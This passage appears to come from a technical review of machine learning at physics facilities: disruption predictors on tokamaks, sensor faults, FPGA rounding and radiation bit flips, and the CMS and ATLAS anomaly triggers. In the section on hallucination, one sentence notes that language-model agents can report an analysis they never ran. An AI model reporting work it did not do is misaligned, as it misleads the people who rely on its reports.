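A disruption predictor can be trained to predict whether a discharge will disrupt. Every moment of a disrupting discharge then counts as a positive example, including early moments when nothing is wrong yet. It can also be trained to predict when the disruption will come, using survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating the time until an event. Much of the training then goes into moments long before the disruption, when the signals contain little information about it. A third option is to predict whether a disruption will come within a set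 horizon, such as the next 40 milliseconds. This matches the decision the control system has to make, but the label changes from "no" to "yes" at an arbitrary moment while the plasma changes gradually.

Koshizuka and Yaguchi borrowed a remedy called temporal label smoothing from hospital warning systems. On DIII-D, their label rises gradually from 0 at 120 milliseconds before the end to about 0.27 at 80 milliseconds and 1 at 40 milliseconds, then stays at 1.

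They set each alarm threshold on a separate portion of the data, aiming for false alarms in about 1% of normal discharges, and then applied it unchanged to new discharges. An alarm counted as correct only if it came at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption. Late and repeated alarms counted as wrong. The table gives averages over three training runs. The rows for "when" use the better of two standard survival models on each machine. F1 combines the two percentages into one score, where 1 is perfect.

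| Tokamak | What the model learned | Disruptions caught in time | Alarms that were right | F1 | False alarms per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | Whether | 9% | 62% | 0.162 | 2,112 |
| C-Mod | When | 13% | 25% | 0.162 | 2,887 |
| C-Mod | Within a horizon, smoothed | 23% | 36% | 0.278 | 1,549 |
| C-Mod | Within a horizon, random forest | 29% | 32% | 0.308 | 4,647 |
| DIII-D | Whether | 8% | 38% | 0.129 | 338 |
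| DIII-D | When | 19% | 29% | 0.220 | 94 |
| DIII-D | Within a horizon, smoothed | 41% | 37% | 0.384 | 238 |
| DIII-D | Within a horizon, random forest | 27% | 39% | 0.311 | 39 |
| EAST | Whether | 29% | 72% | 0.385 | 686 |
| EAST | When | 33% | 55% | 0.407 | 55 |
| EAST | Within a horizon, smoothed | 76% | 82% | 0.781 | 52 |
| EAST | Within a horizon, random forest | 22% | 42% | 0.286 | 3 |

A random forest is an older method that averages the votes of many decision trees. Models with a set horizon did best on every machine. Smoothing clearly helped the neural network, whose F1 on DIII-D was only 0.044 with an abrupt label at 40 milliseconds. Nothing in the table comes close to ITER's 95%. A simplified network reached an F1 of 0.941 on EAST, but it scored lower than the full network on the other two machines.

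The rates in the last column are per 24 hours of plasma, which take a long time to accumulate. The C-Mod test contained less than seven minutes of normal plasma, so a rate of 4,647 per 24 hours corresponds to about 22 false alarms. On DIII-D, where a normal discharge in the test lasted about 4 seconds, 238 per 24 hours corresponds to a false alarm in roughly 1% of discharges.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in longer discharges. ITER aims for full-power discharges of 300 to 500 seconds. At the same steady rate, a 400-second discharge would have about one false alarm on average, putting almost every attempt to reach full power at risk of a needless shutdown. At the smoothed model's rate on EAST, about one discharge in four would have a false alarm. To limit false alarms to 1% of 400-second discharges, a predictor could raise only about two in 24 hours of plasma. The problem would be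 smaller if alarms cluster at the start and end of a discharge, as they may, but a false-alarm rate per discharge still means little without the discharge's length.

The random forest on EAST nearly met that limit, with three. It caught only 22% of disruptions in time, and almost all of its wrong alarms were late or repeated alarms in discharges that did disrupt. Its high threshold delayed many alarms that would otherwise have come in time.

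Other studies report much better results, partly because their tests are easier. *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting 91.66% of disruptions with a false-alarm rate of 2.73%, but it required only 10 milliseconds of warning. Its test had 97 discharges, 24 of which disrupted. The model missed two of those 24, and two more misses would have cut its detection rate to 83%.

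Measured performance also depends on how a test scores each discharge. DisruptionBench reported an AUC of up to 0.97 on C-Mod for a network that predicts whether a discharge will disrupt. Koshizuka and Yaguchi's version of that network reached 0.724. The original test gave each discharge a single score, so a brief spike earlier in a normal discharge did not lower the AUC. Koshizuka and Yaguchi used the highest score at any time, because a live system would act on the spike. They also changed some training settings, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

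### Why training runs differ

Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained their smoothed model three times on the same DIII-D data, with different random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. The three F1 scores were 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613.

The networks differed less than this suggests. A threshold-free measure of how well they ranked disrupting discharges above normal ones ranged only from 0.773 to 0.865. Much of the difference came from the threshold used to turn their scores into alarms. The DIII-D data used to set it included 664 normal discharges, so with a 1% target for false alarms, the threshold depended on about seven of them, those with the highest scores. When Koshizuka and Yaguchi redrew the discharges at random without changing the networks, the average F1 still ranged from 0.288 to 0.526.

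A tokamak runs one trained network, and the average of 0.384 doesn't describe any of the three that an operator might have installed. For a safety function, engineers have to test the exact network and threshold in use, and repeat the test whenever they retrain. They could train several networks and keep the best, but they would then need fresh data to measure its performance.

Repeatability can also be a reason to choose a weaker method. The random forest's average on DIII-D was lower, at 0.311, but its runs varied so little that even the worst must have scored above 0.26. An engineer responsible for the machine could reasonably prefer the random forest to a network that might score only 0.098.

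### Should the alarm be too sensitive?

The argument for accepting many false alarms is that a needless shutdown wastes one discharge, while an unmitigated disruption at full current could stop ITER for a long time. By the threshold formula, even a small probability of such a disruption justifies a shutdown.

A needless shutdown does harm beyond the lost discharge. Mitigation itself puts heat and stress on the machine, and ITER will keep a *disruption budget* that counts mitigated disruptions as well as unmitigated ones. False warnings can also change how operators use the system. In the illustrative tokamak, operators would see five false warnings for every correct one. They might raise the threshold, wait for a second sign or switch the system off, and the detection rate measured beforehand would then no longer apply.

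This second objection is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it from tokamaks, and there seems to be no documented case of operators disabling a disruption system because of false alarms. Strait and colleagues reported in 2019 that JET used mitigation routinely and that most live systems relied on simple thresholds for one or a few physical signals, such as an instability that has stopped rotating with the plasma. Engineers may have trusted thresholds more than machine learning, or just found them easier to build. The frequent false alarms at EXL-50U show that a team will at least test a sensitive alarm on a small machine.

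Engineers can require the score to stay high for a while before an alarm goes off. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) tested a requirement of 200 milliseconds, and notes that such a delay can reduce false alarms but lead to more misses. The delay also shortens the warning time, so it can't be used for disruptions that develop in tens of milliseconds.

The JET study shows that "false alarm" is hard to define. Some of its false alarms came close to real instabilities from which the plasma recovered. When the researchers counted these as correct detections, the false-alarm rate fell and the success rate rose significantly. False alarms are even harder to identify on a live system, because mitigation ends the discharge and nobody sees what would have happened without it. Operators who complain about needless shutdowns and engineers who defend every shutdown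 may therefore both be wrong in some cases.

A better compromise is to match the action to the strength of the evidence. Strait and colleagues describe systems that take a mild preventive step at a low threshold and trigger mitigation only at a higher one. On J-TEXT, closing the gas valve needlessly probably does much less harm than ending the discharge needlessly. The low threshold can therefore be sensitive without its false alarms wearing out the machine or frustrating the operators.

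Mild steps usually need earlier warnings, though, which are less reliable. When Koshizuka and Yaguchi moved the deadline from 40 to 300 milliseconds before the disruption, the smoothed model's ranking score on EAST fell from 0.975 to 0.403, where guessing would give about 0.3. A survival model, which learns when the disruption will come, still scored 0.770. Their results favour a set horizon for triggering mitigation, but operators who also want to avoid disruptions may need a second model for the longer warning.

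## Why a model that passed its tests fails in operation

Researchers usually test a model on recordings from the machine that supplied its training data, with working sensors and on an ordinary computer. During an experiment, the machine may behave differently, a sensor may fail, or the chip that runs the model may round or corrupt its numbers. The model normally keeps producing outputs in the usual format, so operators also need to know whether they could detect a wrong output.

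### Distribution shift and drift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. Engineers call it *drift* when it grows over time. Rajput, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* that few machine-learning models for accelerators have reached operation and even fewer have stayed in use for long. They attribute this mainly to drift.

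A model can remain accurate when its inputs drift. For example, a model that reports a fault when the beam current falls by half still works if the normal current rises by 5%. In *concept drift*, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes, as when an ageing magnet produces a weaker field at the same current. The readings can look normal while the predictions become wrong. A monitor that checks only the inputs would flag the harmless rise in beam current and might miss the ageing magnet.

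Some shifts have causes that operators can measure. If they change a magnet setting, they can give the model the new setting as an extra input, and the model can interpolate between settings in its training data. It may still fail at a setting far outside that range. Collider triggers have a similar problem when there is a change in *pileup*, the number of additional collisions that overlap in one detector readout.

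Other causes are hard to measure or even identify. Ion sources run down, high-voltage parts degrade and components warm up. At SPEAR3, an electron storage ring in California, operators often had to correct the beam's path. Investigators found that these corrections correlated most closely with the surrounding temperature, probably because the ring and its injector were expanding and contracting. Data also tend to shift after a long shutdown, so an unchanged model that worked in December may be wrong in March.

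### A beam or focus the network has not seen

X-ray ptychography provides an example of a changed instrument. The detector records the brightness of the scattered waves but not their phase, and the image depends on both. Conventional software recovers the phase through hundreds of rounds of correction. A neural network can produce the image directly from the recorded pattern, and on one large dataset it was about 555 times as fast.

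Each diffraction pattern depends on both the sample and the beam, so a network trained with one beam learns to undo the effects of that beam. Vong, Henke and colleagues (2025), in *Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks*, trained networks with a beam from one experiment on the Velociprobe, an instrument at Argonne. The best of them reconstructed other samples from the same instrument about as well as networks trained on those samples. None of them worked well on a tungsten sample from another Argonne instrument, whose beam was very different.

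Performance on new data depended on how similar the new beam was to the training beam. Image quality recovered when the team added the missing beam to the training set without making the set larger. One network learned four beams from three instruments with little loss.

The choice of training samples mattered less, as long as they contained enough fine detail. Vong and colleagues scored the images by how closely they agreed with the conventional reconstruction at increasingly fine levels of detail. On a circuit board, a network trained on computer-generated shapes with a real beam scored 0.56, and one trained on real measurements of a single test pattern scored 0.51.

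A scientist would probably notice the failures between instruments, because the images are visibly poor. Smaller changes in the beam are more worrying, and researchers have studied them very little.

*PtyRANNOSAUR* (Loehr, Raja and colleagues, 2026) measured how a gradual change in focus affects a network that reconstructs atomic-scale images from electron microscope data. The network takes about 5 seconds, compared with the 30 minutes the team allowed the conventional software. One version was trained on simulated data with a defocus (the distance between the beam's focus and the top of the sample) of 3 to 7 nanometres. The team scored each image by its *loss*, which is 0 for a perfect match, and judged by eye that images with a loss below about 0.05 were good. Outside the training range, the loss for one simulated crystal was 0.09 at a defocus of 0 and 0.12 at 13 nanometres.

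At 0, the image was too dim but still showed the closest atoms separately, whereas at 13 they blurred together. In a second crystal, the network also produced what the paper calls "spurious peaks in high symmetry locations". A peak in such an image normally means a column of atoms, and a scientist might expect to find columns at symmetrical positions, but nothing in the image shows that these peaks are false.

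The network did tolerate a defocus range of about 8 nanometres, twice the range it was trained on and similar to the tolerance of conventional software. Loehr and colleagues argue that, within the training range, a bad image can be a useful warning of bad data, since data that cause the network to fail usually cause the conventional method to fail too. The false peaks appeared outside that range, where they advise checking the image with another method.

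### Moving a disruption predictor to another tokamak

A new tokamak has no disruption data of its own, so its first predictor must be built from other machines' data, simulation or both. The predictor that Liu and colleagues moved from EAST to J-TEXT had to work on much shorter discharges, which typically last less than 0.8 seconds on J-TEXT compared with about 10 seconds on EAST. The team looked for signs of a disruption in the last 125 milliseconds on EAST, but only in the last 25 on J-TEXT.

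On 200 EAST discharges, half of which disrupted, the original network detected 91% of disruptions and raised false alarms in 10% of normal discharges. The table lists the results for 1,596 J-TEXT discharges, of which 296 disrupted.

| Training | Disruptions detected | False alarms in normal discharges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled EAST discharges | 99% | 91% | 26% |
| The same, after pre-training on unlabelled EAST data | 79% | 56% | 50% |
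| With simulated J-TEXT signals added | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| With simulated signals adjusted to resemble real ones | 69% | 45% | 57% |

The third row shows the effect of differences between simulated and real signals. The team simulated J-TEXT plasmas and calculated what its sensors would have recorded, but the results lacked the noise and imperfections of real instruments. Adding these simulated signals made the predictor worse. The team then kept the signals' timing but adjusted the strength of each frequency to match real EAST recordings, which raised the accuracy to 57%.

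This is a smaller success than it seems, because a program that never gave a warning would have been right in 81% of these discharges. The adjusted simulations also barely helped the network tell disruptions from normal plasma. Its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 23 percentage points without simulated signals and by 24 with the adjusted ones. Most of the gain in accuracy came from raising fewer alarms, both correct and false, in a test where most discharges were normal.

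Operators would notice within a day if a disruption predictor was stopping nine out of ten normal discharges, but they would learn that it had missed a disruption only when the plasma disrupted.

### Faulty sensors

A model can also fail on a familiar machine if one of its inputs is wrong. Most networks require a number from every sensor at every moment, so software has to fill in any missing reading. If it fills in a zero, the network treats the zero as a measurement.

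*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* tested how models handle faulty sensor readings, using recordings from MAST, a former British tokamak. The models predicted the plasma current 100 milliseconds ahead, and a disruption alarm went off if the predicted current fell too low. When zeros replaced the last readings in the input to an LSTM, a network that reads the signals in time order, its prediction error rose by 212% and it caught none of the 50 disruptions in the test. The error of a decision-tree model rose by only 37%, probably because it used summaries such as each signal's average and slope, which a few bad readings change less.

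When the software filled the gaps with an average value, the LSTM caught all 50 disruptions again. The test can't show whether this repair worked, because every discharge in it disrupted, and an alarm that always went off would also have caught all 50.

This silence looks normal to an operator, as it did with the SLAC stations whose data went unrecorded. The danger is greatest just before a disruption, when heat and electromagnetic interference are most likely to disable sensors.

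Sensors can also fail together. In 300 MAST discharges, the instruments that measure plasma density and light from hydrogen were each missing about 15% of their readings on average. The gaps matched exactly because one electronic trigger started both instruments, so neither could have covered for the other.

The MAST study covered dead sensors and dropouts but not miscalibrated sensors, which are harder to catch because their readings stay within the normal range. If the electron microscope's focus control were off by 8 nanometres, for example, the operator would read a defocus of 5 nanometres, in the middle of the network's training range, when the true value was 13. The false atoms would then appear in an image that the operator had good reason to trust. Gravitational-wave detectors add false signals of their own, short bursts of noise called glitches.

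One remedy is to estimate the missing reading from the other sensors. *FusionMAE* (2025) describes a network that replaces missing or invalid tokamak signals before they reach a disruption predictor. The estimate relies on how the sensors normally vary together, so it is likely to be least accurate when the plasma behaves unusually. It will also look plausible, so anyone who sees only the repaired signal will not notice the sensor fault. Using fewer sensors avoids some of these problems, but as Rajput and colleagues point out, it also discards information that could have made the model more accurate.

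### Rounding on a small chip

In *Real-Time Plasma State Prediction via FPGA-Accelerated Quantized Recurrent Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Gaytan-Villarreal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compressed a network that predicts the state of a DIII-D plasma 20 milliseconds ahead, so that it could run on an FPGA. They first removed 95% of its parameters, which raised its error on the most recent discharges by only 1.9%.

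They then stored each number in 16 bits, a format that runs from −32 to just under 32 in steps of about 0.001. Converting the trained network without further training raised its error roughly fiftyfold. Continuing the training with rounding applied, so that the network could adapt to it, brought the error back to within 2.8% of the unrounded network's error.

Most networks lose much less accuracy to rounding. *FPGA-Enabled Machine Learning Applications in Earth Observation* (2025), a review of satellite work, found that the loss rarely exceeds 1%, although one network lost more than 50% at every precision its developers tried. Extra bits soon stop helping. For a network on a radiation-resistant FPGA, *Enabling Low-Latency Machine learning on Radiation-Hard FPGAs with hls4ml* (2026) settled on 10 bits for the stored weights because higher precision brought almost no improvement.

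Rounding errors are the easiest in this section to catch, because the same input always produces the same error. Engineers can copy the chip's arithmetic exactly in ordinary software and run the copy on millions of recorded events before they install anything. *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (Baldi, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes how CMS has built such copies into its standard software. Engineers miss the error only if they test the original network and install the rounded one.

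A less obvious risk is that a smaller network can do well on one test and much worse on later data. Gaytan-Villarreal and colleagues sorted their discharges by date, trained on the oldest 17,676, and tested 25 smaller networks on the next 982 and then on the latest 990. One network's error was 4.4% above the full network's on the earlier test and 54.3% above it on the later one. Another did slightly better than the full network on the earlier test and 26.9% worse on the later one. A team that ran only the earlier test could have chosen either network for the machine. Both lacked a component called a residual block, and keeping even one such block prevented this large loss of accuracy.

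### Bit flips caused by radiation

A particle that passes through a chip can flip a stored bit. If the bit belongs to one of the network's weights, the network keeps using the wrong value until someone reloads the memory. In an FPGA, a flip can also change the circuit itself, because the chip's configuration memory determines which circuit it forms. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) treats flips in configuration memory as the main threat, since it makes up most of the chip's storage.

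*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a neural network on an FPGA in an intense neutron beam. A bit in the FPGA's memory flipped about every 46 seconds. The network used 3.9% of that memory, so a flip that could affect it came about every 20 minutes.

The harm from bit flips depends on the network. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated flips in several networks. The error of a network that estimates the momentum of particle jets at CMS rose by 5% once 1.8% of its weight bits were wrong. For a network that predicts when boiling water stops cooling a hot surface properly, 0.06% was enough to cause the same rise. If both networks had been the size of the one in the neutron beam and had picked up errors at the same rate, the boiling network's error would have risen by 5% in about two hours and the jet network's in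 about 60 hours.

The damage from a bit flip also depends on the bit's position. Flipping the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value by one step, while flipping the highest changes it by 128 steps. Ma and Bloom found that the top two bits accounted for about 87% of the damage.

CMS plans to install tens of thousands of chips with small neural networks close to the collisions, where Baldi and colleagues estimate that radiation is 1,000 times the level in outer space. They found that flipping any bit in the weights of a small version of this network made its output worse. In a larger and more accurate version, only 6% of the bits mattered. A small network seems to have no spare capacity to compensate for an error, so engineers who shrink a network to fit the chip may have to protect all of it. The usual protection is to store three copies of each weight and take a majority vote, which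 triples the storage.

Bit flips can also stop the electronics around the network, and such failures are easier to notice. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.44 million flips in a neural network trigger at Belle II, the detector at SuperKEKB. The team looked for processing that froze, runs that took too long and output that the next system couldn't read. All but one of 5,908 runs of the full design failed. The team flipped bits far more often than real radiation would, so the result shows which parts are weak but not how often they will fail.

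The simulated system ran for an average of 110 microseconds before the existing checks registered a failure. Checks between the processing stages, which detect when a data stream stops, cut this to 44 microseconds. Neither kind of check would detect a readable message that gives the wrong particle energy, and the study did not count such errors.

### Why a wrong output can look certain

An operator who sees a blurred image or a probability near 50% at least knows to be careful, but networks can also be wrong without any such sign.

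In image reconstruction, many objects could have produced the same measurements, so a neural network fills in what the data don't determine with whatever was common in its training images. It can therefore draw a sharp edge or an extra galaxy that isn't in the sky. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) defines such hallucinations as features too large for noise to explain. The paper found that networks with similar accuracy can hallucinate to different degrees, so an accuracy score doesn't show which one is safer. Its measure of hallucination needs the true image for comparison, so it can help a team choose a network but can't flag a false galaxy during an observation. Language-model agents can make a similar mistake by reporting an analysis they never ran.

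For a classifier, the cause is partly the formula that turns a score s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A simple model with one input x and the score s = 2(x − 2), trained on values of x between 0 and 4, gives a probability of 88% at x = 3 and 99.99999% at x = 10. It had no training data near x = 10, but the score keeps growing with distance from the boundary between the two classes, and the probability grows with it. Neural networks are more complicated but often behave the same way. The rule for when to shut down a plasma assumes that events given a 1% probability happen 1% of the time, and a team that checked this on last year's plasmas doesn't know whether it holds for a new kind of plasma.

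Some networks estimate their own uncertainty, but this estimate also comes from training. The DIII-D network gives an expected error with each prediction, kept between limits set during training. The expected error can't exceed the upper limit, however strange the plasma is. Partly for this reason, the full system uses an *ensemble*, several separately trained networks whose disagreement can reveal unfamiliar data.

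### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it does not

*Random error* varies from one measurement to the next and tends to cancel in an average. *Systematic error* pushes every measurement the same way. If b is the systematic error, σ the typical random error of one measurement and n the number of independent measurements, then the typical error of the average is

√(b² + σ²/n)

Suppose a sensor has a random error of 10% and also reads 2% too high. One reading is typically off by about 10%. The average of 100 readings has a random error of only 1%, and its total error is about 2.2%. With 10,000 readings, the total error is still 2%. Because the random error is now so small, the scientist has more reason to believe the wrong value than at the start.

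The microscope network makes both kinds of error. It reconstructs an image in small overlapping patches and averages more than 40 of them at each point. On simulated materials, averaging cut the median loss from 0.053 to 0.020. This is a smaller improvement than independent errors would give, probably because neighbouring patches share much of their data and so repeat many of the same mistakes. At the wrong defocus, every patch has the same fault, so averaging does not remove it. Scanning the sample again would produce another dim image or the same false atoms, which would falsely reassure an operator who repeated the scan as a check.

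### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

The usual remedy is to train on more varied data, and good evidence supports this when engineers know what will vary. The ptychography network handled four beams once it had trained on four. Two versions of the microscope network, trained on different thicknesses, together cover samples from 5 to 27 nanometres thick. Liu and colleagues pre-trained their predictor on 18 million unlabelled segments of EAST data, and the difference between its detection and false-alarm rates on J-TEXT grew from 8 to 23 percentage points. Their simulations achieved smaller gains.

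The added data must also resemble what the machine will produce. Unadjusted simulations made the J-TEXT predictor worse. Vong and colleagues trained one network on smooth random textures, and its images of a circuit board showed only coarse, repeating patterns. Varied training data also require a lot of computing time and storage. The data for one version of the microscope network take about 700 processor-hours to simulate and fill nearly 500 gigabytes, yet cover only one narrow set of microscope settings.

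A facility can also keep retraining the model on new data. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* describes a predictor that does this from a new machine's first discharge and adjusts its alarm threshold as it runs. When replayed on EAST data, it gave premature alarms in 1.76% of cases, though late alarms were more common. Retraining can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses accuracy on old conditions as it learns new ones. That would matter at an accelerator that returns to last month's settings. Disruption predictors are also hard to retrain because they learn most from disruptions, which ITER has to avoid.

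Neither approach can supply examples of kinds of disruption that have never happened. ITER's plasma will get much of its heat from its own fusion reactions. Liu and colleagues expect this heating, along with new ways for impurities to build up, to cause disruptions unlike any in past data. Varied training might still help if these disruptions have the same early signs as familiar ones, but nobody can test that before ITER runs.

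The same problem affects collider searches for new particles. Physicists can train a trigger's neural network on simulations of particles that theorists have proposed. If a collision produces something nobody proposed, the network still has to assign it to one of the categories it was trained on, and if it chooses "background", the trigger discards the collision. CMS tries to address this with networks that select unusual collisions, but these networks also have to learn from past data what counts as usual.

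## Errors that discard collision data for good

The first stage of the CMS trigger keeps data from about one in 400 proton bunch crossings. The detector's electronics overwrite the rest, so if a rejected collision contained an unknown particle, no later analysis can find it. Wrongly rejecting a collision is therefore an *irrecoverable loss*, unlike mislabeling a stored one, which physicists can correct years later.

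*Selection bias* is easier to deal with. A trigger that keeps some kinds of collision more often than others distorts the sample, but physicists can correct for this if they know the trigger's *efficiency*, the share of each kind that it keeps. If they find n recorded collisions of one kind and the efficiency is ε, the number that took place is about

n / ε

The number of collisions that took place can be estimated by dividing the number recorded by the efficiency, the fraction that gets recorded. With 600 recorded collisions and an efficiency of 60%, the estimate is about 1,000. At an efficiency of 0.1%, a single recorded collision would also give an estimate of about 1,000, but a very rough one. At an efficiency of zero, the calculation can't give an estimate. The correction recovers only the count, so the data from about 400 collisions in the first example are still missing, which matters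 if one of them was unlike the others.

The trigger's efficiency could be close to zero for some hypothetical particles. A heavy, slow charged particle may still be inside the detector when the next bunches cross 25 nanoseconds later. Its signals are then split across several readouts, and the trigger may not identify it in any of them. In the second half of 2024, CMS saved some of the coarse data from the trigger's first stage without applying any trigger conditions, and searched them for such particles. This reduces the loss, but the coarse data cannot replace the full detector readout.

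### How the first stage chooses

Summers reports in *Realtime Anomaly Detection with the CMS Level-1 Global Trigger Test Crate* that CMS built its trigger from around 100 FPGAs. The first stage makes 40 million decisions a second, some of them for gaps in the beams, and has 3.8 microseconds for each. It passes on about 100,000 *events* a second, each consisting of everything the detector records from one crossing of the beams.

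The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports 141 purpose-built algorithms in the existing first stage of the trigger. Each looks for a particular pattern, such as an energetic muon, and the trigger keeps any event that matches at least one of these patterns.

Such a menu has gaps. As Gerlach and colleagues explain, an algorithm written for one known process works well for it but is too inflexible for a broad search. A more general algorithm needs a high momentum threshold to keep its rate down, so it loses new particles that leave only low-energy traces. CMS added two neural networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to look for unusual events that the rest of the menu might reject.

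### How AXOL1TL and CICADA score an event

Both networks are based on an *autoencoder*, which compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. CMS trains it on *zero-bias data*, events recorded at random regardless of their content. Nearly all of these are ordinary, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild ordinary events well and usually does worse on unusual ones. The size of the error can serve as an *anomaly score*, and the trigger keeps an event if its score passes a threshold.

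AXOL1TL works with particles that the trigger has already reconstructed. It takes up to four electrons or photons, four muons and ten jets (sprays of particles), plus the momentum imbalance that an invisible particle would leave. Three numbers describe each one, giving 57 inputs in total. The network reduces these to 28 numbers, then 15, then 8.

A complete autoencoder would now rebuild the 57 inputs, but CMS leaves that half off the chip to save space and time. It can do so because AXOL1TL is a *variational* autoencoder, whose training pulls the eight numbers towards zero for common events. The score used in 2024 was the sum of their squares:

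score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

The network has only 2,187 adjustable parameters. The CMS Collaboration reports that the network has a latency of 50 nanoseconds and uses 4.3% of the chip's basic logic.

CICADA runs before the trigger has reconstructed any particles. It sums 4,032 energy readings from the calorimeter, which measures particle energies, into an 18-by-14 grid. Its autoencoder rebuilds the grid, and the score depends on the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt energies.

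This autoencoder has about 300,000 parameters, far too many for the chip. CMS therefore trains a small network to predict the autoencoder's score directly from the grid, a technique called *knowledge distillation*. The version on the chip has 4,112 parameters and takes 81 nanoseconds.

Random events almost never have high scores, so the small network would learn little about high-scoring events from zero-bias data alone. Engineers also train it on events known to have high scores. Gerlach and colleagues used simulated top quarks for this in their study of possible replacements. The choice of high-scoring examples probably affects which strange events the small network scores correctly. Vami (2026) writes in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that no assumption about the signal enters at any stage, which is true of the large autoencoder but probably not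 of the small network.

Small networks trained to imitate larger ones also copy high scores less precisely than low ones. In *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, Abson, Canelli and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate one about 325 times its size. The two agreed closely on average, but the small network's scores for individual events varied more around the large network's at the high end, where a trigger sets its threshold.

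### What the networks recorded in 2024

Published accounts differ on when CMS began using the networks. Abson and colleagues give 2023 for both, and Vami writes that both ran throughout 2024. But in 2023 AXOL1TL ran only on a parallel copy of the trigger hardware, which did not affect what CMS recorded. At a conference in October 2024, Quinnan said that AXOL1TL had been taking data since May and that CMS had deployed CICADA that same month.

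The CMS Collaboration's event counts support the later dates. The table gives the amount of data taken in inverse femtobarns, each of which is roughly 80 trillion proton collisions. A "unique" event is one that no other first-stage algorithm selected.

| Network and threshold | Data-taking | Events selected | Unique events | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL, medium | 54.7 | 4,216 million | 738 million | 17.5% |
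| AXOL1TL, tight | 54.7 | 2,617 million | 318 million | 12.2% |
| AXOL1TL, very tight | 54.7 | 948 million | 48 million | 5.0% |
| CICADA, medium | 0.59 | 12.5 million | 2.2 million | 17.3% |
| CICADA, tight | 0.59 | 6.5 million | 0.7 million | 10.2% |
| CICADA, very tight | 0.95 | 13.5 million | 3.5 million | 25.5% |

CMS says the two networks together selected more than four billion events, but AXOL1TL selected more than 99% of them. CICADA's record is too short to show much. Its strictest threshold selected more events per unit of data than its tight one, so either the threshold or the conditions must have differed during the extra running time.

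The unique events added little to the first stage's output. Vami puts them at less than 1% of the total rate, or fewer than 1,000 a second.

The last column is less encouraging, because the unique share falls from 17.5% to 5.0% as AXOL1TL's threshold rises. CMS would have kept most of the highest-scoring events even without AXOL1TL.

### The 2025 redesign and GELATO

CMS changed AXOL1TL considerably in 2025. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) explains that the fifth version first converts each event into a set of learned features. Its score is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt values, instead of the sum of squares used in 2024. At the same total rate, the new version kept a larger share of most simulated signals CMS tried. An event can pass one version and fail the other, so an analysis that combines data from both years needs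 a separate efficiency for each.

ATLAS has its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, which uses a neural network in each of its two stages. The first-stage network is an autoencoder that was trained against another network that tried to tell rebuilt events from real ones, which makes the rebuilt events more realistic. The second-stage network examines only events that the first stage selected, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover events that the first stage missed.

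Giacalone gives GELATO's rates as one event per second in the first stage, where the target is 500 per second, and one every ten seconds in the second, where the target is 10 per second. If ATLAS did not reach these targets before the LHC shut down in mid-2026, it will have to wait for the upgraded machine.

### Four selections per million crossings

Suppose a trigger team gives an anomaly network a budget of 150 events a second. At 40 million crossings a second, it can select

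150 / 40,000,000 = 0.00000375

of them, or about four in a million. The threshold then sits so far out in the tail of the scores that a small shift changes the rate a lot.

If the scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. Suppose a change in the detector raises every score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of events above the old average grows only from 50% to 54%, but the trigger rate grows from 150 to about 240 a second. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would roughly triple the trigger rate. These numbers only illustrate the problem, because real scores don't follow a bell curve, and the rate would rise less if the distribution had a longer tail.

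A trigger that exceeds its allotted rate uses up capacity that other triggers need, because the detector can read out only about 100,000 events a second in total. CMS prepared five thresholds for each network, from very loose to very tight, and says such rate-controlled settings made it practical to run the networks on a live detector.

A downward shift in the network's scores does not harm the other triggers, so operators may be slower to react. If every score falls by a tenth of a standard deviation, the network keeps about 93 events a second and discards almost 40% of those it would otherwise have kept.

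The chips can count how many events pass each threshold, so operators can see a change in the rate within seconds. Choosing the right threshold in advance is harder. Only about four in a million zero-bias events would pass it, and measuring the rate to within 10% takes about 100 passing events, which requires 27 million zero-bias events. In one long CMS run from 2016, the data available to researchers included about 34 zero-bias events for each second of the run. At that rate, collecting 27 million would take nine days.

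A strict threshold also rejects most of what the network is supposed to find. Abson and colleagues tested their large network on simulated leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles. Its AUC was 86%, but it kept only 13.5% of the leptoquarks when the threshold let through one ordinary event in 100, and 0.05% when it let through one in 100,000. At the stricter threshold, it kept about 4% of another hypothetical particle, which decays into four electrons or muons. All the ordinary events in this test contained an energetic electron or muon, so the rates don't translate directly into a share of all crossings.

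### A trigger that adjusts its own thresholds

Pileup falls during a run as the beams lose protons. Events become less busy and their scores drop, so a fixed threshold lets fewer and fewer of them through.

Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, tested a controller that adjusts a trigger's threshold to keep its event rate steady. They replayed a 16.5-hour CMS run from 2016, which supplied 1.99 million zero-bias events. One simplified trigger added up the momentum of the jets, and another used an autoencoder. Each was meant to keep one event in 400, or 100,000 a second.

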